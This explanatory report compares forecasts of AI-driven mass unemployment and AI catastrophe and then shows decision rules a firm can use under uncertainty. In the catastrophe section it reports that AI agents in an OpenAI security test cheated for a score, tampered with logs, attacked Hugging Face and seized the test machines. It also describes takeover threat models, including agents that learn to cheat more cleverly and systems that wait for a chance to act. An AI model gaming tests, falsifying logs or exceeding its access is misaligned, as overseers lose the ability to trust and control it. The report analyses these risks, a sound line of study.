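In Citrini's scenario, bond yields fall because investors expect people to spend less. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that investors instead expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December because inflation was too high. Citrini allowed four months for yields to fall, so the prediction could still come true by early 2027, but yields have risen so far.

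Citrini's forecast was more accurate on real wages. The pay and price figures in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) do not show that AI held pay down, because the conflict with Iran had also raised energy prices. Still, the rise in hourly pay was the smallest in almost six years, so weak demand for workers may have played a part.

ServiceNow (2026) reported strong growth and raised its target for AI contracts to $1.7 billion, but its shares still fell further than Citrini had imagined (Schneider, Köhler and colleagues, *US-Softwarekonzern ServiceNow belastet*, 2026). UA.News' *ServiceNow shares fall 24% after quarterly report* (2026) mentions slightly disappointing profits and fear that AI will undermine subscription software. Investors were therefore acting on something like Citrini's story, though the company's revenue showed little sign of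 it. They may yet be right, because existing contracts can keep revenue growing for a while after new sales slow.

Unemployment is low in 2026, as it is in the scenario. But the large number of job openings is evidence against the scenario, in which openings collapse before unemployment rises.

### What economists and AI specialists expect

Karger and colleagues tried to separate forecasts of AI from forecasts of its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. Respondents forecast the US economy first without assuming anything about AI, and then assuming that AI reaches one of three levels by 2030.

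- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as they do them now.

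On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters were a little more sceptical, giving the slow scenario 45% and the rapid one 13%.

The main measure of the effect on work was labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Participation falls when people give up looking, whereas the unemployment rate does not count them. Participation was 62.6% in early 2025. The table shows each group's median forecasts.

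| | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation in 2030, no assumption about AI | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Participation in 2030, rapid scenario | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Participation in 2050, no assumption about AI | 58% | 60% | 58% |
| Participation in 2050, rapid scenario | 55% | 54% | 55% |
| Yearly economic growth in the late 2040s, no assumption about AI | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
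| Yearly economic growth in the late 2040s, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |

The economists expected unemployment of 5% in 2030, or 6% in the rapid scenario. Even for 2050, the AI specialists' median in the rapid scenario was 8%, which is below Amodei's range. Unemployment of 10% in 2030 would be about two standard deviations above the median of the economists' answers, so they considered it unlikely but not absurd.

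Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would leave about 10 million fewer jobs in 2050 than slow progress would. The economists expect labour force participation to fall from 62% in early 2026 to 55% in the rapid scenario and to 59.2% in the slow one, mostly because the population is ageing. Among about 270 million adults, that 4.2-point difference is about 11 million people, which the researchers round down. They warn that the two scenarios may differ in ways unrelated to AI. Some of these people might also stop working by choice, because the economists expect the typical household to be richer in the rapid scenario. Citrini's scenario has about as many additional people unemployed by mid-2028.

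The uncertainty around the medians is large. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a companion summary from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the economists' 80% interval for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress as 45.5% to 61%. At the low end, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

The survey has weaknesses. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and ended up with 121, including only two of the famous economists they had sought. Adjusting the economists' answers for experience and region made little difference to the main results. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have drawn answers towards the past. Its rapid scenario combines excellent software with excellent robots, so nobody forecast what would happen if AI mastered office work while robots lagged behind. That future would best fit Citrini's story. Including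 excellent robots in the scenario may also partly explain why the economists expected rapid progress to shrink the share of manual jobs much more than that of office jobs, the opposite of what Citrini imagines.

Most respondents answered before the rapid progress of 2026, so they might now give the rapid scenario a probability above 14%. Their economic forecasts might not change much, though, since a similar panel surveyed in February 2026 considered rapid progress more likely but gave almost the same forecasts.

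### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

Karger and colleagues answered this with a variance decomposition, which divides the total spread of the forecasts into parts that add up to 100%. They combined the economists' probability distributions into one and treated the slow and moderate scenarios as a single scenario. The total then splits in two:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

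The first part is the spread that would remain if everyone knew how fast AI would progress. The second is the spread that comes from not knowing how fast it will progress. They then divided each part into the uncertainty each economist expressed and the disagreement between economists.

| Source of the spread | Participation in 2050 | Unemployment in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about outcomes at a given pace of AI progress | 56.7% | 81.0% |
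| Disagreement between economists about those outcomes | 39.7% | 15.3% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the pace | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Disagreement between economists about the pace | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The economists disagree almost entirely about how AI will affect the economy, rather than how fast it will improve. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario less than about a 7% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 20%. If one economist gives it 7% and another 20%, and both expect rapid progress to lower labor force participation by four points, their overall forecasts differ by only about half a point. The economists' estimates of the effects vary much more, with a standard deviation of about four points for 2050.

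The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that experts disagree mainly about AI's future abilities. The method Karger and colleagues used may explain part of the conflict. They merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so any disagreement over which of these is more likely counts as disagreement about the economy. They also acknowledge that two economists may imagine quite different AI systems when they read the description of rapid progress. The survey may not have captured the most extreme expectations in the AI industry. The result is convincing for disputes among economists, but less so for those between economists and people like Amodei.

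If it holds, better forecasts of AI's abilities will do little to settle the argument about jobs. Evidence about how firms and workers respond to AI would help more.

### What the labour data show

The most worrying evidence concerns young workers. A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, described by Karger and colleagues, found that after generative AI spread, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. Older workers were hardly affected, and pay in the exposed jobs rose. This would make sense if firms were keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners.

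But other things changed at the same time. US job openings peaked at 12.3 million in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and then fell as the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers but no link to whether their firms had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing beginners, the decline should be larger in firms that use it. The Danish result weakens the case that AI caused the decline but doesn't rule it out, because a firm that hasn't adopted AI might still hire fewer beginners in anticipation of it, or because it is losing customers to rivals that use it.

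Companies attribute few layoffs to AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026, Fortune reported in December. That is about 5,000 a month, roughly 1% of the monthly rise in unemployment now needed for Citrini's forecast to come true on time. The count leaves out vacancies that firms never filled, and it may include layoffs that firms blamed on AI but made for other reasons. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres has added 319,000 jobs above trend, though few people laid off from jobs such as graphic design will be able to take them.

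The information industry, which includes software and media, stands out for its layoffs. Its layoff rate reached 2.7% in October, the highest on record apart from the start of the pandemic, according to NDTV Profit. Layoffs in the whole economy fell to their lowest level in more than two years, but hiring was slow, so people with jobs were fairly secure while new graduates and the unemployed struggled to find work.

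In November, US employers cut 6,000 jobs, and unemployment fell to 4.0% only because 178,000 people left the labour force. The participation rate was 61.8%, already halfway between its early 2025 level and the 61% that economists forecast for 2030. According to IBTimes UK, the data cannot show why people left, though economists mention retirement and tighter immigration. The number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job fell by 547,000 that month. That number should rise if AI is making people give up looking for work, though a single month is weak evidence.

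These figures show that AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States by late 2026, but it could still have seriously harmed small groups. If two million young people worked in the most exposed occupations, for example, a 13% loss would be 260,000 jobs, or about 0.15% of the labour force. Monthly job counts are also too unreliable to reveal a modest effect. Officials first estimated that the economy had added 60,000 jobs in September, then revised the figure to 3,000.

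Amodei's range could still come true in 2030 without any sign of it in 2026, because some effects would appear only later. Employers who dislike firing people can shrink for years by not replacing those who leave, and then cut many jobs at once in a recession. The Los Angeles Times reports that Samuel Tombs of the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics expects job growth to slow to 50,000 a month in the first half of 2027, partly because of AI. In Citrini's scenario, there is a recession by the second quarter of 2027, and new unemployment claims reach 487,000 in a week in the third quarter.

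The most convincing early sign of mass job loss would be firms that use AI losing more jobs than similar firms that do not. Openings for office work would probably also fall while the economy kept growing, and the number of people who want a job but have stopped looking would rise. In autumn 2026, total job openings were rising and the number of people who had stopped looking had just fallen.

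## How well supported are forecasts of AI catastrophe?

There is good evidence that AI agents sometimes break rules to reach a goal, but almost no direct evidence about whether this could grow into a permanent loss of human control. Forecasters have to rely on judgement for the later steps, and informed people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe range from below 1% to above 90%.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe cover different events. In a takeover, AI systems decide what happens in the world and people cannot stop them. Extinction means everyone dies. An existential catastrophe destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, so a takeover that people survive could count as one. Some forecasts only cover events up to a certain date, and some assume that somebody builds extremely capable AI.

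### The argument for a takeover

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known case for expecting catastrophe in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out their reasoning. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model does well in training, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the model will do in a new situation. Training for success also tends to produce systems that pursue goals, in the way a chess program pursues a win.

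Those goals may not be the ones the developers wanted. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, but people ended up with other desires too, such as a craving for ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses everyone at almost every mental task, to have similarly unexpected goals and little use for humans. They think it would win a conflict because it could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself within minutes and invent weapons people had never imagined. They conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die.

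This forecast is conditional and has no date. Kraus thinks it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the intended goals (the alignment problem), whether an AI with the wrong goals could defeat humanity, and what people will do before superintelligence exists. Developers, unlike evolution, can stop training, run tests and make changes. They could also use weaker AI systems to monitor stronger ones and to work on alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that tests on a system too weak to kill everyone reveal little about one that could. Kraus objects that they never show why the change from one to the other should be so abrupt.

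In the book's story of a takeover, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the end of its training, yet its developer does no real safety testing and no country has meaningful AI regulation. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported, but developers do test their models and can be fined by the EU. Kraus was right to find the story's lack of testing and regulation implausible, though the real tests and laws may still be inadequate.

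Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, by November 2029. In this account, AI soon speeds up AI research, and agents that outperform the best people become common. Training rewards high scores, so the agents learn to cheat, and punishing them sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) lists the means Christiano thinks the agents could use against governments, including cyberattacks, manipulation, new weapons and robots.

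Christiano has no quantitative model and says that any figure is a subjective opinion. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, which implies a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years. By November, Christiano had raised the estimated chance of sustained acceleration in AI progress from a half to about two-thirds, and put the chance of a takeover at roughly even if developers built AI as fast as they could.

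Christiano also told the Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer, the leading cause in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths. AI would overtake it only if the lifetime risk of dying from AI were at least 20%.

The deadline makes Christiano's forecast easier to check, but an uneventful 2029 would be only weak evidence against it. Suppose one forecaster gave a takeover a 15% chance and another gave it 1%. If no takeover happens, someone who had trusted them equally should favour the second by only about 54 to 46.

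### Six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divided the argument into six premises about the period to 2070. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The table adds superforecasters' figures from *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith) and quick guesses from *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares).

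| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, 2023 | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as research or hacking | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 90% |
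| 4. Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |

The superforecasters considered the first three premises together twice as likely as Carlsmith did. But they put the last three together at 0.5%, while Carlsmith put them at 25% and Soares at 90%. So they disagree mainly about what happens after companies have built dangerous systems. The sixth premise is partly a question of ethics, as Carlsmith points out, so no observation could settle it. If the superforecasters had accepted it as readily as Carlsmith did, their product would still be 0.5%.

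When asked directly for the chance that all six premises were true, the superforecasters said 1%, five times the product of their separate answers. The median of the direct answers need not equal the product of the medians for each premise, and people may also forget to assume the earlier premises when they judge the later ones. Carlsmith's own estimate ranged from 1% to 40% with low and high estimates for each premise, and in 2022 Carlsmith raised the central figure from 5% to more than 10%.

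### How dependence changes the number

Suppose six premises each have an 80% chance. If the later ones are no more likely when the earlier ones come true, the chance of all six is

0.8⁶ = 26%

But the first two may come true for a reason that makes the others more likely as well, such as a reckless race between developers. If the last four rise to 90% once the first two hold, the result is

0.8² × 0.9⁴ = 42%

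Soares thinks Carlsmith's method produces figures that are much too low because people neglect this effect. Cautious people also tend to stay near 50% when they are unsure. If they give 50% at every step, a six-step argument comes out at 1.6% and a three-step one at 12.5%, whatever the argument is about. Soares's own figure rose from 69% to 77% when he used three steps instead of six.

Carlsmith replies that some predictions do need many separate things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack. When a common cause links the steps, such as very rapid AI progress or generally incompetent institutions, a forecaster should make that cause a premise. This seems the best remedy, because other people can then look for evidence of the cause. It also helps show which steps the cause does not affect. For example, incompetent governments do not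 make the technical problem of alignment harder.

Other advocates start from the number of ways things could go wrong. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin above 90% and describes survival as the narrow path. Suppose four routes to disaster each have a 10% chance: a sudden takeover, a gradual loss of control, an engineered pandemic and a coup by people who control AI.

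| How the routes are related | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| They always occur together | 10% |
| They are independent | 34% |
| No two ever occur together | 40% |

Routes to AI catastrophe can exclude each other when protecting against one opens another. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies, which could prevent misuse but concentrate power.

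A tendency to occur together therefore makes it more likely that all the premises in a chain come true, but less likely that at least one of the routes occurs.

Whether a forecast starts from the conditions for catastrophe or the conditions for survival matters as much as the arithmetic. Soares imagines someone who thinks that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival, so catastrophe is likely. Carlsmith objects that humanity might survive without one of the three, but accepts that catastrophe might likewise happen even if one of his own six premises is false. Eli Lifland makes a similar complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, that Carlsmith asks how people could avoid a catastrophe instead of how they could reach a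 state where one is very unlikely.

A sceptic and an advocate can thus read the same research, be moderately unsure about every step, and put the probability of catastrophe at 5% and 77% respectively. They differ because the sceptic multiplies the probabilities of the steps to disaster, while the advocate multiplies those of the steps to safety. Neither estimate deserves much confidence until the forecaster has explained why the steps are necessary and how they depend on each other.

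### What the tournament found

The table gives the median forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which is still the largest organised comparison of such estimates. The extinction figures appear in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), and the others appear in a summary by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute.

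| AI causes | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| The death of over 10% of humanity by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| The death of over 10% of humanity by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| The death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |

The medians don't show how widely the experts disagree. A quarter of them put the probability of extinction at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

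The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and their views of long-term risk. Experts and superforecasters also scored almost the same on those questions, so the scores give little basis for choosing between the experts' estimate of 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, though one may still be better than the other.

The experts made smaller errors about AI's abilities, which is some reason to trust them more on when powerful AI will arrive. But its arrival is not the main source of disagreement. In 2023 the superforecasters gave Carlsmith's first premise an 80% chance of being true, yet gave the whole argument a 1% chance.

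Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, although they could earn money by persuading others. One participant commented on Carlsmith's post that their group hardly argued. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought concerned forecasters and sceptics together for a longer discussion, which it described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Results from alignment research would do most to change the concerned group's minds, while the sceptics would look for lethal new technologies and AI systems that harmfully seek power. The two groups disagreed less about the more distant future, so part of the dispute is about timing.

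### What happened in 2026

The tournament ended shortly before ChatGPT appeared, so its participants had not seen agents like today's. Carlsmith's first two premises now look close to settled, since AI systems make major discoveries in mathematics and companies spend enormous sums on agents. Setting the probability of both to 100% raises Carlsmith's original result from 5% to about 10%, but the superforecasters' product only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Rapid progress could matter more by making the later premises more likely, because it leaves less time to solve the alignment problem. Soares would be much more hopeful if AGI arrived after 2070.

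The incident that Christiano considers most revealing happened during a computer security test at OpenAI. AI agents cheated to get a good score, tampered with logs, attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and took over the computers running the test. Christiano thinks an attempted takeover would follow almost the same course. But the agents did not treat people as obstacles, and they had no ambition to seize control of everything.

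This is evidence for the third premise, because it shows that a leading developer could not reliably prevent such behaviour. It is weaker evidence for the fourth, which requires more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. It provides very little evidence about the fifth, since nobody has seen AI systems hold on to power while governments tried to take it back.

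When a developer stops training after an incident, that is some evidence against the fourth and fifth premises. Carlsmith expected early failures to provoke corrections of this kind, as nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power. If such corrections work, serious incidents make a later catastrophe less likely. But a short pause at one company does not show that competitors would stop for a year, at great expense, while others carried on. Carlsmith also warns that corrections may come too late if AI speeds up AI research.

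It is only mildly reassuring that no worse incident has happened so far. A system with long-term goals might behave well until it had a good chance of success, so a year without a serious incident could mean either that the system is safe or that it is waiting. Researchers would learn far more if they could read a model's goals directly than they can from counting incidents.

### Can these probabilities guide policy?

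Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of AI catastrophe are poorly supported. Insurers estimate accident rates from many similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid impact, though nobody has observed one, because they have records of thousands of small impacts and a physical theory that connects them to large ones. AI forecasters have no such theory, and the tournament's participants mostly gave reasons that anyone might give in conversation.

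Even if forecasting skill carried over to an event as unusual as an AI catastrophe, a good track record would not show that a forecaster can estimate very small risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that, under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. In practice, therefore, scores cannot identify a forecaster who reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%.

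This objection is strongest against very small probabilities. By the same formula, the required number of forecasts is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the lowest probability the forecaster will give. Someone who never went below 15% would be detected after about 2,000 forecasts. A habit of exaggeration large enough to explain Christiano's 15% could therefore be detected in principle, though a forecaster could still be accurate about everything else and wrong about AI.

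Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it. Carlsmith admits that most of his friends and colleagues are concerned about AI. But the same experts have underestimated AI's abilities, so not all of their errors exaggerate the danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk of catastrophe is negligible. A reader replied that uncertainty about the risk should also make them less confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it is not evidence that the risk is small.

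Others think the size of the possible loss justifies preparing without a reliable probability. Sarma and colleagues compare AI with military contingencies, and add that plans for hard cases often prove useful in easier ones. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that such probabilities are useful for policy, even for unique events. Multiplying the world's 8.3 billion people by a 1% chance of extinction gives 83 million expected deaths, and even a 0.01% chance gives 830,000. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this kind of multiplication can justify almost anything if the imagined loss is large enough.

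The reply works for inexpensive precautions, such as better protection against the theft of models or a duty to report serious incidents. These would be worthwhile whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, and they would also help against ordinary crime. The reply does not work for a worldwide halt to advanced AI, which would delay medical and scientific benefits for everyone. The case for a halt depends heavily on which figure is closer to the truth, and governments cannot determine that with present methods.

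### Catastrophe and mass job loss compared

Forecasts of AI catastrophe and of mass unemployment have a similar weakness. The evidence about AI's abilities is fairly good for both, but most of the disagreement is about how firms, governments or the AI systems themselves would respond. The two forecasts differ much more in what people could do after a mistake.

Unemployment can fall again after it rises, as it did in the United States, from 10% in October 2009 to 5% six years later, although many people who lost their jobs never recovered their earlier pay. Governments that underestimate job losses can raise benefits, cut taxes or pay for retraining once they see the figures. A permanent takeover by AI would by definition leave no chance to recover, so governments would have to act on evidence of what AI can do before they saw the harm.

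Mass job loss would also give better warning than a takeover. Job openings, layoffs and pay would probably worsen over several months, and nothing in a labour market deliberately hides job losses. The same statistics would give poor warning of a takeover, because a developer could build a dangerous system and use it internally before most employers had adopted anything like it. Consistent with this, neither the institute's concerned forecasters nor its sceptics expected near-term economic effects to change their minds much about catastrophe.

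Researchers also have less data on catastrophe than on employment. They can compare employment across occupations, firms and countries every month, but their evidence on catastrophe comes from a small number of incidents and laboratory tests. AI companies hold much of the important information, and Christiano complains that outsiders who examine it often cannot publish what they find.

Far more people can act against job loss than against an AI takeover. Any national government or central bank can respond to job loss, and an employer such as a retailer or hospital can decide this year how many people to train. The power to reduce the risk of a takeover lies mainly with the leading developers and the governments that can regulate them or control the supply of advanced chips. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty to monitor most of those chips and stop research that could lead to superintelligence,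 but rival powers would have to agree to it before either had suffered the harm. A retailer or hospital can do little about that risk beyond securing its own systems and limiting what its AI agents may do.

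## How can a firm choose a plan when forecasts disagree?

Most firms cannot change the course of AI, but they still have to decide how much to invest in it while forecasters disagree. A firm can choose a plan without first finding out which forecaster is right. It can work out how each plan would turn out in each possible future, check how much the choice depends on how likely each future is, and favour a plan that it can change later.

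### Three plans and three futures

Suppose a firm with 500 employees writes business software. It can commit fully to AI now, by rebuilding all its products and teams around AI agents. It can invest in stages, by converting one product line this year and the others only if that goes well. Or it can wait two years and then decide. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each plan would add to the firm's profits over five years, in millions of dollars.

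| Plan | Slow progress | Continued progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | −40 | 30 | 120 |
| Invest in stages | −10 | 25 | 90 |
| Wait | 0 | 5 | −30 |

If progress is slow, the firm that commits has rebuilt its products around agents that never become good enough. If progress is rapid, the firm that waits loses customers to rivals that moved earlier.

### Expected value

The expected value of a plan is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a cautious forecaster gives slow progress a 30% chance, continued progress 50% and rapid progress 20%. The expected values are then

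Commit: 0.3 × (−40) + 0.5 × 30 + 0.2 × 120 = 27

Stages: 0.3 × (−10) + 0.5 × 25 + 0.2 × 90 = 27.5

Wait: 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × (−30) = −3.5

An optimistic forecaster gives slow progress only a 20% chance and rapid progress a 30% chance. With those probabilities, the expected value is 43 for committing, 37.5 for investing in stages and −6.5 for waiting.

The forecasters disagree about the best plan, but waiting comes last under both forecasts, so the firm can rule it out without deciding which forecaster is right. The other two plans are very close under the cautious forecast. Moving one percentage point of probability from slow to rapid progress puts commitment ahead, by 28.6 to 28.5, and nobody can forecast AI that precisely.

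Expected value also shows the cost of trusting the wrong forecaster. A firm that commits gives up $0.5 million on average if the cautious forecaster is right, while a firm that invests in stages gives up $5.5 million on average if the optimist is right. Committing is therefore the cheaper mistake on average, but the average hides a possible loss of $40 million, which only some firms could absorb.

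### Minimax regret

A firm that trusts neither forecaster can leave out the probabilities and compare regrets. A plan's regret in a given future is the amount by which its payoff falls short of the best plan's payoff in that future. Under the minimax regret rule, the firm chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

| Plan | Slow | Continued | Rapid | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
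| Commit | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Invest in stages | 10 | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Wait | 0 | 25 | 150 | 150 |

Under this rule, the firm should invest in stages, although that is not the best plan in any of the three futures. Economists have used the same rule to compare climate policies when they disagreed about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide or how much damage warming does.

Other rules that need no forecast can favour a different plan. Under the maximin rule, a firm picks the plan with the least bad worst outcome. It also invests in stages, because it would lose at most $10 million. But a firm that treats the three futures as equally likely commits, because the average payoff is $36.7 million, compared with $35 million for investing in stages. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy,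 no method for deep uncertainty gives policymakers a single solution. The choice of rule depends on what the firm most wants to avoid, so managers should agree on the rule before they see which plan it favours.

### What a better forecast is worth

Before choosing, the firm could pay for a study of where AI is heading. Someone who knew the future would wait if progress was going to be slow and commit otherwise. With the cautious forecaster's probabilities, that would be worth

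0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.2 × 120 = 39

The best plan without this knowledge is worth $27.5 million, so perfect information is worth $11.5 million to this firm, and no study can be worth more. The limit is $8 million under the optimistic forecast.

A real study would sometimes be wrong. Suppose it predicts whether progress will be slow and is right four times out of five. The firm should commit if the study predicts that progress won't be slow. If it predicts slow progress, the firm should invest in stages, because the study is not reliable enough to justify waiting. Used this way, the study is worth $5 million, less than half as much as perfect information.

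A study's value also depends on which question it answers. On the cautious forecast, learning for certain whether progress will be slow is worth the full $11.5 million, because the firm would commit in both of the other futures. A study that cannot rule out slow progress, and shows only whether progress would otherwise be continued or rapid, is worth about $3.4 million, even if it is always right. The firm should therefore pay first to find out whether progress will be slow. More generally, Sarma and colleagues argue that better forecasts remain valuable to planners who do not bet on a date, because such forecasts reduce surprises and show when to reconsider a plan.

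### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, which Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes as a way to make better decisions rather than better predictions. The method grew out of an argument at RAND about computer simulations of combat. When a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations provided insight, not predictions. Planners who use robust decision making run a model to learn when a plan would fail, which does not require predicting what will happen.

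The planners propose a plan, test it against many possible futures, look for what the failures have in common, and revise the plan. They then test the new version in the same way.

Suppose the software firm proposes to invest in stages. Its bank could call in its loans if the firm lost more than $20 million, so the firm counts any larger loss as a failure. Besides the pace of progress, it is unsure whether the price of AI will double and whether customers will buy less software. Combining these uncertainties gives 12 futures, with these payoffs in millions of dollars.

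| Progress | Neither happens | AI prices double | Demand falls | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | −10 | −15 | −25 | −30 |
| Continued | 25 | 10 | −5 | −20 |
| Rapid | 90 | 60 | 40 | 10 |

The plan fails in only two futures, both with slow progress and falling demand. Higher AI prices never cause a failure on their own. The firm should therefore protect itself against weak demand first, even if its managers worry more about the price of AI. For example, it could rent computing capacity on short contracts. Suppose this costs an extra $3 million in every future but saves $15 million whenever demand falls. The firm's largest loss is then $18 million, so the revised plan passes in all 12 futures.

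If demand holds and AI prices stay normal, the protection lowers the staged plan's expected value on the cautious forecast from 27.5 to 24.5, which is below the 27 for committing. In *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) define robustness as this kind of trade, giving up a little expected performance to do much better in the worst cases.

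Researchers usually do this with a computer model and far more futures. An early RAND study of climate policy used 30 uncertain inputs and 1,611 futures. The futures all matched the record from 1950 to 2000 but then diverged widely. The researchers compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both together and neither. The tax alone did best if new technology spread easily and climate damage was small. Otherwise the combination did best, and it was only slightly worse than the tax in the futures where the tax did best. The researchers then searched by computer for futures that would contradict this conclusion and found none. The search covered only futures that their model could produce, so an error in the model could still have misled them.

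### Real options

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to expand, delay or stop a project later. A firm usually pays for the option now, for example by accepting a higher price for a short contract.

The staged plan lets the firm stop after converting one product line if progress is slow, which limits its loss to $10 million. Suppose a supplier offers a discount if the firm signs a contract to convert every line, and that this would raise the loss to $35 million. On the cautious forecast, slow progress has a 30% chance, so the right to avoid the extra $25 million loss is worth 0.3 × $25 million = $7.5 million, and the firm should refuse any smaller discount.

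*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models when a firm should deploy AI, run a pilot or wait. A firm that deploys now starts earning at once, but it cannot recover the cost. Its system is built around today's models, so it captures only a fraction *ρ* of later improvements in AI. A pilot earns nothing now but teaches the firm how to use AI. The firm then sees how far AI has progressed before it decides whether to deploy.

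In Tewari's illustration, AI's capability is 1 today and will be 1.8 later, on average. Deploying costs 2 and earns 0.8 today. If *ρ* is 0.2, the system will later perform at 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.16, which is worth 1.102 today after discounting. The total is

0.8 − 2 + 1.102 = −0.098

The pilot is worth 0.117 and waiting is worth 0.014, so the firm should run the pilot. If the system is easy to upgrade and *ρ* is 0.8, deploying now is worth 0.358 and is the best choice.

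Faster progress can therefore be a reason to delay full deployment. If AI's expected capability rises from 1.8 to 2.4 and *ρ* stays at 0.2, the value of deploying now rises by 0.114, while the value of the pilot rises by 0.609. Greater uncertainty about AI's future similarly makes the pilot and waiting more valuable, because the firm can decline to deploy if AI disappoints, but it doesn't change the expected value of deploying now.

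A pilot is worth its cost only if it makes the later decision more valuable. In the illustration it costs 0.12, and the firm could pay up to 0.223 before waiting became the better choice. Knowing how to check an agent's work will probably remain useful when the models change, but knowing the quirks of one model may not. Tewari also recommends deciding in advance which results will lead to full deployment and which will end the pilot, because otherwise it can become a permanent expense.

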